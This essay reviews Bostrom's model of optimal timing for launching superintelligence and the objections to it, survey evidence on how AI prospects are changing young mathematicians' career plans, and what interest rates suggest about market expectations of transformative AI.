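In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch a superintelligence if the only aim is to benefit people alive today, a choice no individual can make alone. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He leaves out exotic considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

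He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy compared with never launching if:

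(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p0 the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The best number of years to wait is:

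t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
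| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When safety progress is very slow, it is often best to launch immediately, because waiting barely reduces the risk while people keep dying. If the risk falls 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 19%. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die of other causes that year and miss out on a launch that would have succeeded.

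The best time to launch differs greatly between people. With the same 10% yearly progress, someone with eight years left would accept a risk of about 54%, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait until the risk had fallen to 13%. Bostrom notes that an old person might still prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and a young person might prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

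In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study a finished AGI. In this model, the best strategy is often to build AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper ignores future generations and most of what living people care about. Many people would refuse even a 1% risk of human extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks it would be wrong to take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and the paper doesn't discuss consent. Commenters on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the paper's online version, also point out that living people care about humanity's future.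 Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible one.

Another commenter argued that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by leaving them in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a normal year is good, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Others asked why the main analysis gives so little attention to extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said this progress has so far been slow.

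The calculation also depends heavily on how people value extra years. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He allows for this with a risk-aversion value of 0.26, taken from health economics, on a scale where logarithmic utility is 1. In the simple choice between launching now and never, that value lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%, but a value of 0.9 would lower it to 30%. The case for accepting extreme risks therefore depends on people valuing their thousandth year almost as much as their next one.

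### What people have done so far

The participants in the forum discussion chose to answer a question about how AI timelines had changed their lives, so their answers can't show how common such changes are. One former enthusiast for early retirement had started spending more. Another was planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand but kept saving, because having money put aside made them less anxious. A third was moving from particle physics to AI safety research.

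A survey of 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions provides broader evidence. Three graduate students at MIT conducted it and published the results on October 29, 2026. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents said their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had gone down over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had gone up. It also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

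The question about careers didn't measure how much each student's plans had changed. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would have given the same answer as one whose chance fell from 90% to 10%. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so. It also reports that participation was voluntary and the sample unrepresentative. People who were upset about AI may have been more likely to respond.

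DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart: MIT survey finds AI has 70% of graduate students thinking of leaving") reports that respondents had already changed some of their habits. About 17% paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, and some had become more secretive about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would use AI to solve the problem first.

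These mathematicians weren't necessarily expecting AGI, since AI that is superhuman only at mathematics would be enough to threaten their careers. 76% thought it would make an academic job with the prospect of tenure harder to get. They answered before Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so mathematicians surveyed now might well be more pessimistic. But a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

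Uncertainty about careers extends beyond mathematics. Prospects' *AI and Early Careers* (2026), a British study, found that many young people were at least considering different plans because of AI. Most employers in the study expected entry-level hiring to stay stable for the next three years. Both responses could be reasonable, since a student choosing a career has to think much further ahead than three years.

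Birth rates were falling in many countries long before ChatGPT, for reasons unrelated to AI, so the decline is not evidence that people expect a catastrophe.

### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets offer evidence about what people with money at stake expect. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that an early transition, good or bad, should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Yet real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong. They developed the theory further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

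Low interest rates are better evidence against a confident expectation of the transition than against a modest one. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that money will be useless to them in 30 years. To lend for that long, they would need twice the usual final payment, which adds only about 2.3 percentage points to the yearly rate. With a 20% chance, the increase would be about 0.7 points, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences on rates.

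The argument also assumes that extra money will be less valuable to people once they are rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that this depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth meant only more of today's goods, a rich person would soon have enough of them. But if it also meant new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save more to afford them.

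More recent evidence makes interest rates even harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the returns investors get on these bonds, fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. If news of faster AI progress simply made investors expect to get richer or die sooner, yields should have risen.

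Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in their own spending, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited wealth. AI may also enrich people who save much of their income and buy safe bonds, or it may make the government's finances look more secure. The data can't show which explanation is right. One possibility fits the future in which AI takes jobs while money still matters, because people who expect to lose income have a reason to save more, and their extra saving would push yields down.

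Investors therefore seem to react to AI progress, but their reaction doesn't reveal when they expect the transition. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth hadn't shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

Someone who is sure that markets are wrong about the transition could borrow heavily at a low fixed rate and hope that AI makes the debt easy to repay. But the loan is due on the agreed date, even if the transition comes a year later.
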